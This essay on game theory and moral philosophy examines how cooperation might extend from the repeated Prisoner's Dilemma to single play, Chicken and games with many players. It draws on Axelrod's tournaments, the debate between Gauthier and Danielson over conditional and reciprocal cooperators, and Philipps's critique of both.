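# Extending cooperation from repeated games to the single-play Prisoner's Dilemma, Chicken and games with many players

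## Why repeated play can sustain cooperation and single play does not

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect. Each does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both end up worse off if both defect than if both cooperate. Philosophers and social scientists have used the game since the 1950s as a model of cooperation between people whose agreements nobody enforces. In the best-known case where cooperation can last, the same two players meet repeatedly, so each can respond to a defection by defecting in the next round. The prospect of this retaliation can be enough to keep both of them cooperating.

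Many interactions are not repeated Prisoner's Dilemmas between two players. Two strangers may do business only once, or the players may be a whole city of people who are mostly strangers to each other. In other games, such as Chicken, mutual defection is disastrous for both sides. It is an open problem whether a discriminating strategy, which cooperates with some kinds of player and defects against others, can still do well in these games. The answer depends on what repetition contributes to cooperation.

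### Two payoff tables

Bill has a blue cap and would prefer a red one. Rose has a red cap and would prefer a blue one. Each decides, without seeing the other's choice, whether to hand over a cap or keep it. The example comes from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997), and it gives convenient numbers if each of them values the cap in hand at 1 and the other's cap at 2. Somebody who keeps one cap and receives the other has 3. A swap leaves both with 2, two refusals leave both with 1, and whoever gives a cap away for nothing has 0. Handing over is cooperation, keeping is defection, and Bill's payoff comes first in each cell:

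| Prisoner's Dilemma | Rose cooperates | Rose defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Bill cooperates** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **Bill defects** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

Game theorists label the payoffs T (temptation) for defecting alone, R (reward) for mutual cooperation, P (punishment) for mutual defection and S (the sucker's payoff) for cooperating alone. Any two-player game in which T > R > P > S is a Prisoner's Dilemma. The name comes from a story about a prosecutor who tempts two prisoners, held in separate cells, to confess. *Artificial Morality and Artificial Law* (Philipps, 1994) tells that story with the same four numbers.

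If Rose hands over her cap, Bill gets 2 by handing over his and 3 by keeping it. If she keeps hers, he gets 0 by handing his over and 1 by keeping it. Keeping it gets him 1 more whatever Rose does, so defection strictly dominates cooperation. Bill can work this out without knowing Rose's character or her payoffs. Rose can reason in the same way, and they each get 1 when they could each have had 2.

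Mutual defection is also the game's only Nash equilibrium, a combination of choices in which no player would gain by changing only his own. Mutual cooperation is not an equilibrium, because either player could raise his payoff from 2 to 3 by defecting.

Chicken differs by a single swap in the ranking. Two drivers speed towards each other, and the one who swerves loses face. Swerving counts as cooperation and driving straight on as defection. If neither swerves they crash, so mutual defection is now the worst outcome and the order is T, R, S, P:

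| Chicken | Column cooperates | Column defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Row cooperates** | 2, 2 | 1, 3 |
| **Row defects** | 3, 1 | 0, 0 |

Here nothing dominates. Against a driver who swerves, going straight pays 3 and swerving pays 2. Against a driver who goes straight, swerving pays 1 and going straight pays 0. The best move depends on the other player's move, and there are two equilibria in which one driver yields and the other does not. (There is a third in which each tosses a coin. It pays each driver 1.5 on average, and they crash one time in four.)

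Philipps, a legal philosopher, illustrates Chicken with an example from Michael Taylor and Hugh Ward. Two Dutch farmers have fields behind the same dike, and a storm tide is coming. If both work on the dike, neither loses much time. If only one works, the dike still holds, but he loses the day while his neighbour benefits. If neither works, the sea floods their fields. Each farmer would rather the other did the work, but if he is sure that his neighbour will stay at home, he should do it himself, whereas in the Prisoner's Dilemma he should stay at home too.

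### Tit for Tat

In early 1950, when the Prisoner's Dilemma was new, Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher, mathematicians at the Rand Corporation, persuaded two colleagues to play it a hundred times in a row. The colleagues did not defect in every round. John Nash, commenting on a draft of the report, pointed out that this was not evidence against defecting in a single round, because playing a hundred rounds is a different game from playing one.

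Tit for Tat, the strategy that made the repeated game famous, cooperates on the first move and then copies the other player's previous move. In *The Evolution of Cooperation*, Axelrod (1984) describes two computer tournaments he organised to find out how to play. For the first, he collected fourteen programs from game theorists, added one that moved at random, and had each program play 200 moves against every other program and a copy of itself. The payoffs were 5, 3, 1 and 0, so unbroken mutual cooperation earned each player 600 points a game and unbroken mutual defection earned 200. Tit for Tat, submitted by Anatol Rapoport of the University of Toronto, was the simplest entry and came first with an average of 504 points. The second tournament received sixty-two entries, all from people who knew the results of the first, and Tit for Tat won again.

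Tit for Tat won on its total score, because it sustained cooperation with so many of the other programs. It never defected more often than its opponent, so it could not outscore that opponent in any single game. The eight highest-ranking programs in the first tournament were all "nice", Axelrod's word for never being the first to defect. They averaged between 472 and 504 points, while the best of the rest scored 401.

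JOSS, one of the losing programs, played Tit for Tat but defected without provocation about a tenth of the time. In its game against the real Tit for Tat, one such defection on the sixth move set off alternating retaliations, and another on the twenty-fifth locked both programs into defecting for the remaining 175 moves. JOSS finished ahead, 241 to 236, but each program could have scored 600 if both had cooperated throughout.

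Axelrod's tournaments are poor evidence that Tit for Tat is the best way to play. Axelrod found three other programs that would have won the first one, including a version of Tit for Tat that retaliates only after two defections in a row. Amnon Rapoport, Seale and Colman reanalysed the data in *Is Tit-for-Tat the Answer?* (2015) and concluded that Tit for Tat's success depended on the tournament's design, the criterion of success and the particular payoffs. Anniversary tournaments were held in 2004 and 2005, and Tit for Tat came fourteenth out of fifty in the one closest to Axelrod's rules (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy). The case for reciprocity does not depend on the tournaments, because it can be made with a few lines of algebra.

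### How likely another round must be

Suppose that after every round the same two players have a fixed chance w of meeting again. (The calculations are the same if w is the weight a player gives to the next round relative to the current one.) Suppose also that your opponent uses permanent retaliation, which means he cooperates until you defect and then defects in every later round.

If you always cooperate, you get R in every round, and your expected total is

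R + wR + w²R + … = R / (1 − w).

If you defect now, you get T once. After that he defects for ever, and the best you can do is to defect as well, for P a round:

T + wP + w²P + … = T + wP / (1 − w).

Cooperating is at least as good when R / (1 − w) ≥ T + wP / (1 − w). Multiply through by 1 − w, collect the terms in w, and the condition becomes

w ≥ (T − R) / (T − P).

With payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0, the right-hand side is (3 − 2) / (3 − 1), or 1/2. Waiting a few rounds before defecting makes no difference, because the remaining game is the same after any run of cooperation.

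A defection gains 1 point in the current round and loses 1 point in every round that follows. The expected number of further rounds is w / (1 − w), so the expected loss equals the gain when w = 1/2. At w = 0.9 the cooperator expects 20 points and the defector 12. At w = 0.25 the cooperator expects about 2.7 and the defector about 3.3. At w = 0, which is the single-play game, the cooperator gets 2 and the defector 3.

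Tit for Tat punishes less severely than permanent retaliation, so it has to meet a second condition. A player facing it can alternate between defecting and cooperating, which is unprofitable only if w is at least (T − R) / (R − S). This fraction is again 1/2 with the payoffs here, but 2/3 with Axelrod's, so his players needed a somewhat longer future for Tit for Tat to deter defection than for permanent retaliation to do so.

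After cooperation breaks down, players also lose nothing by carrying out the threat of permanent retaliation. When both expect defection in every later round, defecting is each player's best reply, so neither needs special resolve to keep punishing.

### A known last round

All of this assumes that the players never know they are in the final round. Suppose instead they know that there will be exactly 100 rounds. In round 100 there is no later play to influence, so they face an ordinary Prisoner's Dilemma and both defect. In round 99 they know that both will defect in round 100 whatever they do now, so they have no reason to cooperate and both defect then too. The same reasoning applies to each earlier round, back to round 1. Game theorists call this backward induction. It rules out cooperation in any repeated Prisoner's Dilemma of known length if the players are fully rational and know each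 other to be rational.

Even a very high limit on the number of rounds seems to be enough for backward induction. Shopkeeper Jones cannot make more than one sale a second, and he will not live a thousand years, so he and his customer Smith can be sure that they will do business fewer than a trillion times. If they both know this, they can seemingly start the induction from the trillionth sale. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats the example as a reason to distrust the assumptions behind the induction, and that seems right. To start it in practice, Smith and Jones would have to work out the day on which too little future business remains to be worth protecting, and each would have to trust the other to have done the same calculation.

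In long games of fixed length, however, real players cooperate about as much as they do in games of uncertain length, except in the last few rounds. David Kreps and colleagues showed in 1982 that a little doubt is enough to explain this. If one player thinks there is some chance that the other is playing Tit for Tat, there are equilibria in which both cooperate until near the end. But this explanation depends on later rounds in which a player can benefit from a reputation for reciprocity, and a single-play game has none.

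### Many equilibria

A long future does not guarantee cooperation either. Two players who always defect are in equilibrium whatever the value of w, because neither gains by cooperating with someone who will defect regardless. According to results called folk theorems, when the future matters enough, players can sustain in equilibrium any feasible payoffs that give each of them at least what the others cannot stop him from getting. So for any fraction of rounds, the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma has an equilibrium in which the players cooperate with each other in exactly that fraction.

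Repetition makes cooperation possible for rational players but does not guarantee it. According to the dominance argument, rational players cannot cooperate in single play.

### What repetition supplies

The algebra depends on four unstated conditions. First, there is a record of conduct, so a player can know that the other has defected. Second, the player has a later occasion to respond. Third, the player can recognise the partner, so the one who suffers for the defection is the one who committed it. Fourth, the response can be targeted, because withholding cooperation in a two-player game hurts only the defector.

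Axelrod assumed recognition and memory, but cooperation in nature can work with little of either. Philipps mentions large predatory fish that let small fish clean their teeth. Neither species can tell one individual from another, and elsewhere the big fish would eat the small ones. Recognising the place where the cleaning happens is enough for them to cooperate.

In single play, the two players may see each other, and each may find out afterwards what the other did, but they have no later move in which to respond. They also have no shared history when they choose. A player might have heard how the other treated somebody else, but Axelrod excluded such reputations from his model, so a player could know nothing about his partner except their own past dealings.

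Repeated Chicken keeps all four conditions, but retaliation affects the retaliating player differently. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a player who expects the other to defect raises his own payoff from 0 to 1 by defecting too. In Chicken, he lowers it from 1 to 0, so he hurts himself by carrying out a threat to retaliate. Single-play Chicken also lacks a later occasion on which to retaliate.

Games with many players can be repeated and still lack the other conditions that sustain cooperation. Axelrod, following the psychologist Robyn Dawes, lists the differences from two-player games in a note: the harm from one defection is spread thinly over many people, defectors may be anonymous, and no player has much control over what any other player gets. The biggest loss is the ability to target punishment. In a public goods game, players' contributions grow and everyone shares the proceeds equally,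 so a player who stops contributing to punish one free rider reduces every contributor's share by the same amount.

### Danielson's test and Philipps's warning

Tit for Tat's success also raised the question of whether it is a moral rule. Anatol Rapoport, who entered it in the tournaments, had written with two co-authors in 1976 that its success might be "no more than that of a simple reinforcement schedule". The philosopher Danielson (1986) quoted this remark in *The Moral and Ethical Significance of TIT FOR TAT* but still counted Tit for Tat as a moral rule, and found it remarkable that egoists should choose one so equitable.

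Danielson later took a stricter view in *Artificial Morality* (1992), where he built simple programs, which he called moral robots, and set them against amoral competitors in games such as the Prisoner's Dilemma and Chicken. Philipps reports him as arguing that cooperation for the sake of future gain is only a mechanism of selfishness. A player who keeps his word because w exceeds 1/2 is maximising his own payoff over a longer period, and he would stop if w fell below that. Any lesson about morality in the Prisoner's Dilemma must therefore come from a single encounter with no prospect of later profit.

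Philipps accepted the test but not the conclusion about reciprocity, which he regarded as one of the biological roots of morality. He thought it would be wrong to exclude reciprocity from moral discussion just because modern morality has outgrown it. The disagreement is partly about terminology, but whatever terms are used, Danielson is right that Tit for Tat gives no reason to cooperate with somebody you will never meet again, and that people want such a reason. Philipps's own example is plea bargaining, which went on in Germany even though the law at the time did not permit it. A defendant who confessed in return for a lighter sentence had no court to turn to if the judge ignored the deal.

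Philipps also warned against too much optimism about Axelrod's results. He wrote that Chicken is as important as the Prisoner's Dilemma and rewards morally dubious conduct. Axelrod's programs also always met in pairs. With many players at once, especially anonymous ones, the outcome might be completely different, because a few parasites could live off a cooperative group. Philipps considered the question open, though, and mentioned simulations by Rudolf Schüßler, under looser rules than Axelrod's, in which cooperation did remarkably well. Axelrod himself had listed Chicken and games with more than two players among the possibilities still to be examined.

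To make up for the missing history in a single encounter, Danielson let each player know the other's strategy before moving. A program could then cooperate with one opponent and defect against the next on first meeting, and its strategy could affect what an opponent did without a second round. David Gauthier, whose philosophical work Danielson was extending, had proposed cooperating with anyone who will cooperate in return, but Danielson thought a rational player should be more selective. Axelrod had ruled out advance knowledge of strategies at the start of his book by stipulating that players cannot be sure what the other will do on a given move and cannot commit themselves to a strategy.

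## Strategies that cooperate only with some players

Even without a shared history, a player can treat partners differently if he knows something else about them. If the players move in turn, the later player can see what the other did. If they can inspect each other's decision rules, as Danielson's moral robots could, each can respond to the other's rule.

In *Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, J. V. Howard (1988) imagined a tournament of this kind. The players wear masks, so they can't tell whether they have met an opponent before. But each player receives the text of the opponent's program before moving, and so can recognise the opponent's type.

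### Responding to a move

The philosopher David Hume described two neighbouring farmers, here called Ann and Ben, who would each profit from the other's help. Ben's corn is ripe today and Ann's will be ripe tomorrow. Ann has to decide today whether to help Ben. Ben decides tomorrow whether to help Ann, knowing what she did. In Hume's version, one farmer tells the other, "I have no kindness for you," and expects none in return.

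With the usual payoffs, Ben gets 1 more by staying at home whatever Ann has done, just as Bill did by keeping his cap. Ann can foresee this, so she expects 0 if she helps and 1 if she doesn't. She therefore doesn't help, and both lose their harvests.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets the story out as a table in which Ann chooses a move and Ben chooses a plan for responding to it. He has four plans, and Ann's payoff comes first in each cell:

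| | Ben always cooperates | Ben always defects | Ben imitates Ann | Ben does the opposite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Ann cooperates** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **Ann defects** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 3, 0 |

If Ann were sure that Ben would imitate her, she would cooperate, because she would get 2 instead of 1. But once she has cooperated, Ben does better by defecting. Always defecting gives him the best available payoff whichever move Ann makes, and the game's only equilibrium is for Ann to defect and Ben to always defect. If a coin toss decides who moves first, each player needs a move for going first and a plan for going second, which makes eight strategies each. The only equilibrium among the 64 combinations is still for both players to always defect.

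So it is not enough for one player to see the other's move. Ben could get Ann to cooperate by being an imitator, but only if she could see that he was one before she moved and so respond to his rule.

### Responding to a rule

Gauthier calls a player transparent if others can see his intentions completely. Nobody believes people are transparent, though the Stanford Encyclopedia suggests that firms and countries may come closer, since they may have to deliberate in public before acting.

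Transparent players could use more elaborate strategies than Ben's four, but some combinations of these strategies make no sense. Nigel Howard, who was probably the first to study them systematically, avoided this problem in 1971 by arranging games in a strict hierarchy. The ordinary Prisoner's Dilemma is at the bottom, and each level above it lets one player make his choice depend on the other's. If Ben may respond to Ann's move, the game has the same table as the farmers' game. If Ann may then respond to Ben's plan, she has sixteen strategies, because she can choose to cooperate or defect against each of his four plans.

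Mutual cooperation first becomes an equilibrium at this level and remains one at every higher level. Suppose Ben imitates Ann, and Ann cooperates if he is an imitator but defects if he follows any of the other three plans. Both cooperate and get 2. Ben would do worse with any other plan, because Ann would defect. He would get 1 if he always defected and 0 if he always cooperated. He would also get 0 if he did the opposite of what she does, because he would cooperate when she defected. Ann cannot gain by changing her plan either, because if she defects against an imitator, he defects too and she gets 1.

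Ann's strategy here is in effect Danielson's reciprocal cooperation. She could also cooperate with Ben if he cooperated unconditionally, and this would still be an equilibrium as long as Ben imitated her. But Ben would then lose nothing by switching to unconditional cooperation, since he would get 2 either way. If he did switch, Ann could get 3 by exploiting him. Gauthier and Danielson disagree about whether she should.

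Philipps builds a similar hierarchy and counts the rules at each level. Level zero has 2 rules, to cooperate or to defect, and neither involves any reflection. A first-level rule responds to the other player's expected move, and there are 4 of these, the same as Ben's four plans. A second-level rule responds to the other player's first-level rule, so there are 16 of these. A third-level rule chooses whether to cooperate or defect against each of those 16, so there are 2 to the power of 16, or 65,536.

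On the second level, the rules of Gauthier and Danielson differ in one entry out of four:

| The other player's first-level rule | Gauthier's rule | Danielson's rule |
|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | cooperate | defect |
| Imitate | cooperate | cooperate |
| Do the opposite | defect | defect |
| Always defect | defect | defect |

Philipps observes that Gauthier's rule already exists on the first level, where it is imitation. Danielson's rule does not, because a player following it needs to know what the other player would do if the first defected. A player who looks only at expected moves cannot tell an imitator who is about to cooperate from someone who would cooperate regardless.

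Philipps also thought that a computer could breed such rules. Gauthier's rule, read down the columns of the table, is the string CCDD. Its reverse, DDCC, is the rule of a player who exploits cooperators and gives way to defectors. Cutting both strings after the first letter and swapping the tails produces CDCC, which Philipps expected to fail, and DCDD, which is Danielson's rule.

It is hard to turn Nigel Howard's equilibrium into advice for two people. They would have to settle which level they were playing on and which of them was to be the imitator. And if making a move means forming an intention that the other can see, it isn't clear why the other should expect him to carry it out when he could gain by ignoring it. Danielson's approach partly avoids these questions because he was designing players. For him a conditional strategy is a program that defines a kind of player, and a good program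 is one that does well against a variety of likely opponents. (It is a further question whether a rational person would turn himself into such a player.)

### Four types of player

A discriminating player cares whether a partner will cooperate if the player does, and whether the partner would cooperate even if the player didn't.

An unconditional cooperator cooperates with everybody, and an unconditional defector cooperates with nobody. A conditional cooperator cooperates whenever the partner will cooperate in return. A reciprocal cooperator also requires the partner to be unwilling to cooperate with defectors.

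Gauthier calls the conditional cooperator a constrained maximizer. He contrasts this type with the straightforward maximizer, who chooses whatever gives him the highest payoff on each occasion. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the straightforward maximizer always defects, so he is the unconditional defector. Philipps uses merchants to illustrate the difference between conditional and reciprocal cooperators. A conditionally cooperative merchant always sells at a fair price but doesn't give his goods away, while a reciprocally cooperative merchant sells at a fair price only to customers who bargain for it.

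With payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0, and with every player able to read the others, the four types do as follows. Each cell holds the payoff to the player named at the left of the row:

| | against an unconditional cooperator | against an unconditional defector | against a conditional cooperator | against a reciprocal cooperator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Unconditional cooperator** | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| **Unconditional defector** | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
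| **Conditional cooperator** | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| **Reciprocal cooperator** | 3 | 1 | 2 | 2 |

The bottom two rows are the same except in the first column. Both kinds of discriminating player defect against defectors and get 1, and cooperate with each other and with their own kind and get 2. Against an unconditional cooperator, the conditional cooperator cooperates and gets 2, while the reciprocal cooperator exploits him by defecting and gets 3. So the reciprocal cooperator never does worse than the conditional one.

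The reciprocal cooperator also does at least as well as the unconditional defector in every column. The conditional cooperator does not, because he gives up a point against unconditional cooperators. According to Philipps, Gauthier believed that rationality and morality coincide in conditional cooperation. Danielson saw the lost point as a gap in conditional cooperation's rationality.

### The moral monster

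Gauthier replied that the reciprocal cooperator is a "moral monster", a phrase Danielson then used, with a question mark, as a chapter title. As Philipps reports the exchange, Danielson answered with a moral argument rather than the formal point that his player scores higher. He argued that Gauthier's conditional cooperators support not only each other but also people who cooperate with everybody. Defectors exploit those unconditional cooperators, so Gauthier's players indirectly help defectors survive. Reciprocal cooperators would drive out both the unconditional cooperators and the defectors.

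The payoff table is enough to test this. Suppose that players from a large population meet at random, and write u for the share of unconditional cooperators, d for defectors, c for conditional cooperators and r for reciprocal cooperators. Since the shares add up to 1, the average payoffs come to

- unconditional cooperator: 2(u + c)
- unconditional defector: 1 + 2u
- conditional cooperator: 2 − d
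- reciprocal cooperator: 2 − d + u

A defector's income above the basic 1 point comes entirely from unconditional cooperators, so Danielson is right about its source. Defectors earn more than conditional cooperators when u is greater than c + r, that is, when unconditional cooperators outnumber the two discriminating types together. Reciprocal cooperators earn c + r more than defectors in any mixture.

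In a population of 40% unconditional cooperators, 30% defectors and 30% conditional cooperators, the average payoffs are 1.4, 1.8 and 1.7 respectively, so defectors do best at first. If reciprocal cooperators replace the conditional cooperators, the unconditional cooperators average 0.8, the defectors 1.8 and the reciprocal cooperators 2.1.

Suppose each type's share of the next generation is proportional to its current share times its average payoff. Among Gauthier's players, defectors grow to 39% in the fourth generation. By then, so few players are left for them to exploit that conditional cooperators get higher average payoffs, and defectors fall below 5% in the thirteenth generation. Unconditional cooperators settle at about 10%. Among Danielson's players, defectors reach 37% in the second generation, unconditional cooperators are below 1% by the third, and defectors fall below 5% in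 the seventh.

In this example, reciprocal cooperators eliminate defectors six generations sooner than conditional cooperators do, but conditional cooperators let players who cooperate with everybody survive. On these numbers, Danielson's argument is about speed, and the time saved seems a small gain for the loss of a harmless group.

His argument is stronger once the defectors have gone. Conditional and unconditional cooperators then earn 2 each, so selection no longer limits the number of unconditional cooperators, and their share can drift upwards by chance. If it passes one half, a newly arrived defector earns more than 2 and defectors can spread again. Reciprocal cooperators prevent this because they exploit unconditional cooperators even when there are no defectors. But their advantage is only u, so when the last unconditional cooperator has gone, the two discriminating types earn the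 same, and reciprocal cooperators can also drift out of the population.

None of this refutes Gauthier's charge. An unconditional cooperator gets 0 against both a reciprocal cooperator and a defector, so he has no reason to care which he has met. The exploitation is also wasteful, because the two players get 3 points in total when they could have had 4.

Philipps sided with Gauthier on this point and attacked the form of Danielson's argument. In an illustration taken from Gauthier, a farmer kills all the rabbits in his fields so that the foxes will have nothing to eat. Applied to people, this becomes a policy of eliminating the weak to deprive the wicked of their prey. Philipps, writing in Germany in 1994, gave the example of the demand to get rid of asylum-seekers so that neo-Nazis would have nobody to attack. He concluded that once real people replace the rabbits and foxes, the attempt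 to derive morality from rationality has plainly failed.

But he did not think the argument silly, because people use it all the time. Jeremy Bentham defended usury on similar grounds in the late eighteenth century. In Philipps's summary, usurers shake people out of their sluggishness, like pikes among carp. This persuaded German liberals, and the criminal code of 1871 at first contained no offence of usury, though one was soon added.

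Bentham's version is easier to accept than the farmer's because Bentham's carp are supposed to learn. In the population model, a type can shrink because its members die or change their behavior. If an exploited customer starts to bargain, the reciprocal merchant has taught him something through one bad deal. If the customer is ruined or cannot learn, "monster" is only a slight exaggeration. The payoffs are the same in both cases, so we can't tell from them which description is right.

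### Rules that do not settle on a move

The payoff table applies only if each pair of players arrives at a pair of moves, which may not happen when both players' rules refer to each other.

If two imitators meet, they can both cooperate or both defect, since either way each does what the other does. If an imitator meets a contrarian, who does the opposite of whatever his partner does, no pair of moves fits both rules, because making the same move breaks the contrarian's rule and making different moves breaks the imitator's.

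J. V. Howard points out that if two programs each try to predict the other's move by running the other's program, each will start running the other in an endless loop and neither will ever move. Even a program with a clever rule won't do well unless it can move against a wide range of others, including copies of itself.

Philipps argues that two of Gauthier's players have no difficulty, because either can safely cooperate first, knowing that the other will follow. (Mutual defection would also be consistent, but neither has a reason to start it.) One of Danielson's players can also safely go first when he meets one of Gauthier's. But when two of Danielson's players meet, each has to wait for the other. Whoever commits himself to cooperating becomes someone who will cooperate regardless, and Danielson's reciprocal cooperators exploit such people.

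If two reciprocal cooperators defect against each other, they each get 1 instead of 2, and the reciprocal cooperator's lead over the conditional cooperator shrinks from u to u − r. The reciprocal cooperator then does better than the conditional one only while unconditional cooperators outnumber reciprocal ones. A population of only reciprocal cooperators would do no better than a population of defectors, and a single conditional cooperator who joined it would earn twice as much as everyone else.

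Danielson dealt with the problem by building approximations. His players are programs in PROLOG, a language for logical inference, and they can contain lines that let other programs read and run them. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, it isn't clear that either rule, as usually stated, would ever produce a move when paired with itself, but Danielson built a version of each that cooperates with its copies. His conditional cooperator also cooperates with unconditional cooperators and defects against unconditional defectors. His reciprocal cooperator does as well as the conditional one against defectors, conditional cooperators and its own copies, and gets 3 from unconditional cooperators. The payoff table therefore holds for these programs, although they still cannot be coherently paired with some others.

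Philipps was uneasy about solving the problem with what he called an elegant computer program, because one can run such a program but not grasp it intuitively. He also thought that the undecidable cases were a real feature of the subject and should stay in view. He instead proposed an explicit default rule that two players should cooperate if they follow the same rule and that rule does not determine what they do. He had considered using Kant's categorical imperative as the default, but found it much more plausible than clear. His default comes from professional solidarity, as in the German proverb that one crow does not peck out another's eye. Danielson had already proposed a similar but more restricted rule.

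The default settles what happens when two reciprocal cooperators meet, or two imitators. It does not help when an imitator meets a contrarian, because their rules differ. A more serious difficulty is deciding when two players follow the same rule. The simplest test is whether their programs match word for word, and J. V. Howard showed that a program can check this about itself and an opponent without running anything. He also showed that the test is brittle. Adding a few spaces to one line of the program, and adjusting its stored copy of itself to match, creates a new type whose members cooperate with each other and defect against the original. He suggested comparing only the part of the program that plays the Prisoner's Dilemma, which lets otherwise different players recognise each other. But if two programmers had the same idea and wrote it down differently, their programs would still not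 recognise each other. Later work on programs that read each other uses proofs about behaviour instead of matching text.

Programs can also cooperate when their computing power is unequal. Suppose one program runs on a computer fast enough to work out what a slower opponent will do. J. V. Howard has the fast program make the same move that it forecasts for its opponent. This imitation is a first-level strategy in Nigel Howard's hierarchy, and there is no regress because only one program forecasts the other. The slow program gets 2 if it cooperates and 1 if it defects, so its programmer should have it cooperate. If several programmers submit slow programs that cooperate only with the fast type and with their own copies, every program cooperates with the fast programs, and the fast programs do best. But there could always be a faster program, and no program could forecast all the others.

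Philipps noticed something similar about his levels of rules. Two players' moves can sometimes be determined even when neither player is on a higher level than the other, as with two of Gauthier's players, but the number of undecidable pairs grows as both players' levels rise.

### Whether rationality and morality can meet

The stalemate between two reciprocal cooperators led Philipps to doubt that Danielson's rule is even the more rational one. Each is ready to exploit, so each has good reason to distrust the other. A player who deliberately passed up some chances to exploit people could establish trust, and he wouldn't obviously be less rational for doing so.

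Bargaining also takes time. Philipps cites the sociologist Max Weber on American department stores, which offered everybody the lowest feasible price and did not haggle. Customers relied on this, and the stores contributed a great deal to modern capitalism. Weber traced the practice to religious and moral motives, but it also proved very profitable.

The population figures support Philipps. Both kinds of discriminating player must find out whether a partner will return cooperation. The reciprocal cooperator must also find out what the partner would do if betrayed, which earns him u points per encounter on average. If finding this out loses him more than u points, he would do better to adopt Gauthier's strategy. As he drives out unconditional cooperators, u falls towards zero, so eventually even a very small loss outweighs the gain.

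Philipps's larger claim is that rationality and morality cannot be matched once and for all. Whatever rule seems to combine them, somebody can respond with a higher-level rule, and rationality and morality may then conflict again. Danielson responded to Gauthier's rule in this way. Somebody who thinks Danielson's player a monster can in turn adopt a third-level rule of defecting against anyone who follows Danielson's rule and cooperating with everyone else. On its own this rule would be foolish, because it cooperates with unconditional defectors. Philipps thought it might still survive as a specialist that suppresses one other rule while different rules in the population deal with ordinary defectors.

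He offered this as a hypothesis and said that a formal proof would be an important philosophical insight. His examples make it plausible, but the existence of higher levels does not show that the best rule changes at each one. Which rule does best depends on the number of unconditional cooperators, how hard it is to tell them apart and how stalemates end. Under some assumptions, the best rule may stop changing after a certain level.

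Danielson later became less ambitious. In a survey of artificial morality, he cited his own book as an example of early work in which researchers expected ethics to solve problems that game theorists consider impossible, such as cooperation in a single Prisoner's Dilemma. He wrote that more recent work by Ken Binmore and Brian Skyrms had lowered those expectations.

### When reciprocal cooperators compete with each other

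In the payoff table, discriminating players all earn 2 against each other, so they compete only over what they can get from the unconditional types. In *Competition among cooperators*, Danielson (2002) studied what happens when many different reciprocal strategies compete with each other.

The question came from economics, where David Levine had argued that neither self-interest nor altruism explains how people behave in experiments on bargaining and public goods, because they also seem to care how altruistic their opponents are. Rajiv Sethi and E. Somanathan then gave a general account of reciprocal preferences that can survive under evolutionary pressure. They found that a wide variety could survive, but conjectured that fewer would do so in competition with each other.

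Danielson tested the conjecture with evolutionary models that simulated individual agents, whose reciprocal preferences could differ, playing a variety of games. He found that reciprocity was necessary for the best level of cooperation but not sufficient. In some simulations the agents raced for what he called the "moral high ground". Such a race presumably begins because, where players reward altruism in others, an agent can benefit from being slightly more altruistic than its rivals. In other populations, preferences went through unstable cycles.

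When Danielson built reciprocal mechanisms into the agents, hierarchies formed in which some cooperators exploited others. In the simplest case, which Gauthier had objected to, a reciprocal cooperator exploits an unconditional one. Danielson concluded that if reciprocity is a basic mechanism of cooperation, the interaction that evolves around it will probably be "complex, non-optimal, and resistant to change".

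## Is it rational to adopt a cooperative disposition and keep to it?

Danielson could give his programs any rule he liked and then count their points, but Rose has to decide on her own disposition. She may accept that conditional cooperators earn more than defectors among players who can read each other, and still wonder why she should become one, and why she should act like one when she could keep her red cap and take Bill's as well. Gauthier tried to answer both questions in *Morals by Agreement* (1986).

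Gauthier's opponent is the Foole, a character in Thomas Hobbes's *Leviathan*. The Foole thinks it reasonable to break a promise when the other party has already kept hers and he has nothing more to gain from her. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory and Ethics* (2021) describes three ways of answering him. One is to point out a loss he has overlooked, such as guilt. If guilt takes more than 1 point off the 3 he gets by breaking his promise, he does better to keep it and get 2. Another is to warn him that people will refuse to deal with him later, which makes the game a repeated one. Both answers change the game the Foole described. The third answer is Gauthier's, which accepts the Foole's payoffs and single encounter but argues that he is wrong about rational choice.

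### Players who can read each other perfectly

The argument has four steps:

1. People can choose their dispositions, the settled rules of choice that they bring to a game and act on in it.
2. Other people can read those dispositions, at least to some extent.
3. Conditional cooperators therefore get offers of cooperation that defectors do not get, and do better overall.
4. If it is rational to adopt a disposition, it is rational to act on it.

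Gauthier's definition of a constrained maximizer is long, partly because it has to cover cases where the players must first bargain over what counts as fair cooperation. In the Prisoner's Dilemma the bargain is obvious, and *Rational Intention, Rational Action* (Mintoff 1993) simplifies the definition to say that a constrained maximizer cooperates if and only if she expects more from cooperating than she would get from mutual defection.

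Suppose Rose thinks Bill will cooperate with probability x. With payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0, her expected payoff from cooperating is 2x, and mutual defection would give her 1. If she is a constrained maximizer, she compares these two and cooperates when x is more than 1/2. A straightforward maximizer compares 2x with his expected payoff from defecting now, which is always 2x + 1, so he never cooperates. The two types may have the same information and desires, and differ only in what they compare cooperation with.

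Now suppose that everybody can see everybody else's disposition, and that Rose has to choose hers before she meets anyone. As a defector she would get 1 from conditional cooperators and defectors alike. As a conditional cooperator who meets her own kind with probability m, she can expect

2m + (1 − m) = 1 + m,

which is more than 1 unless there are no other conditional cooperators at all. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy presents the choice of disposition as a game in its own right, in which two conditional cooperators get 2 each and every other pair gets 1 each. Conditional cooperation is weakly dominant in this game. It never does worse than defection, and it sometimes does better.

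Gauthier knew of an argument for the opposite conclusion. A defector gets 3 and a cooperator gets 2 if the others are going to cooperate, and the two do equally well if the others are going to defect, so it seems better to be a defector. Gauthier rejected this argument because what the others do depends on whether they see a cooperator or a defector. In *Straight Versus Constrained Maximization*, Sobel (1993) agreed that the argument fails, but thought that a less ambitious version could work for people with the right beliefs and values. He also found closely related flaws in the argument that Gauthier preferred.

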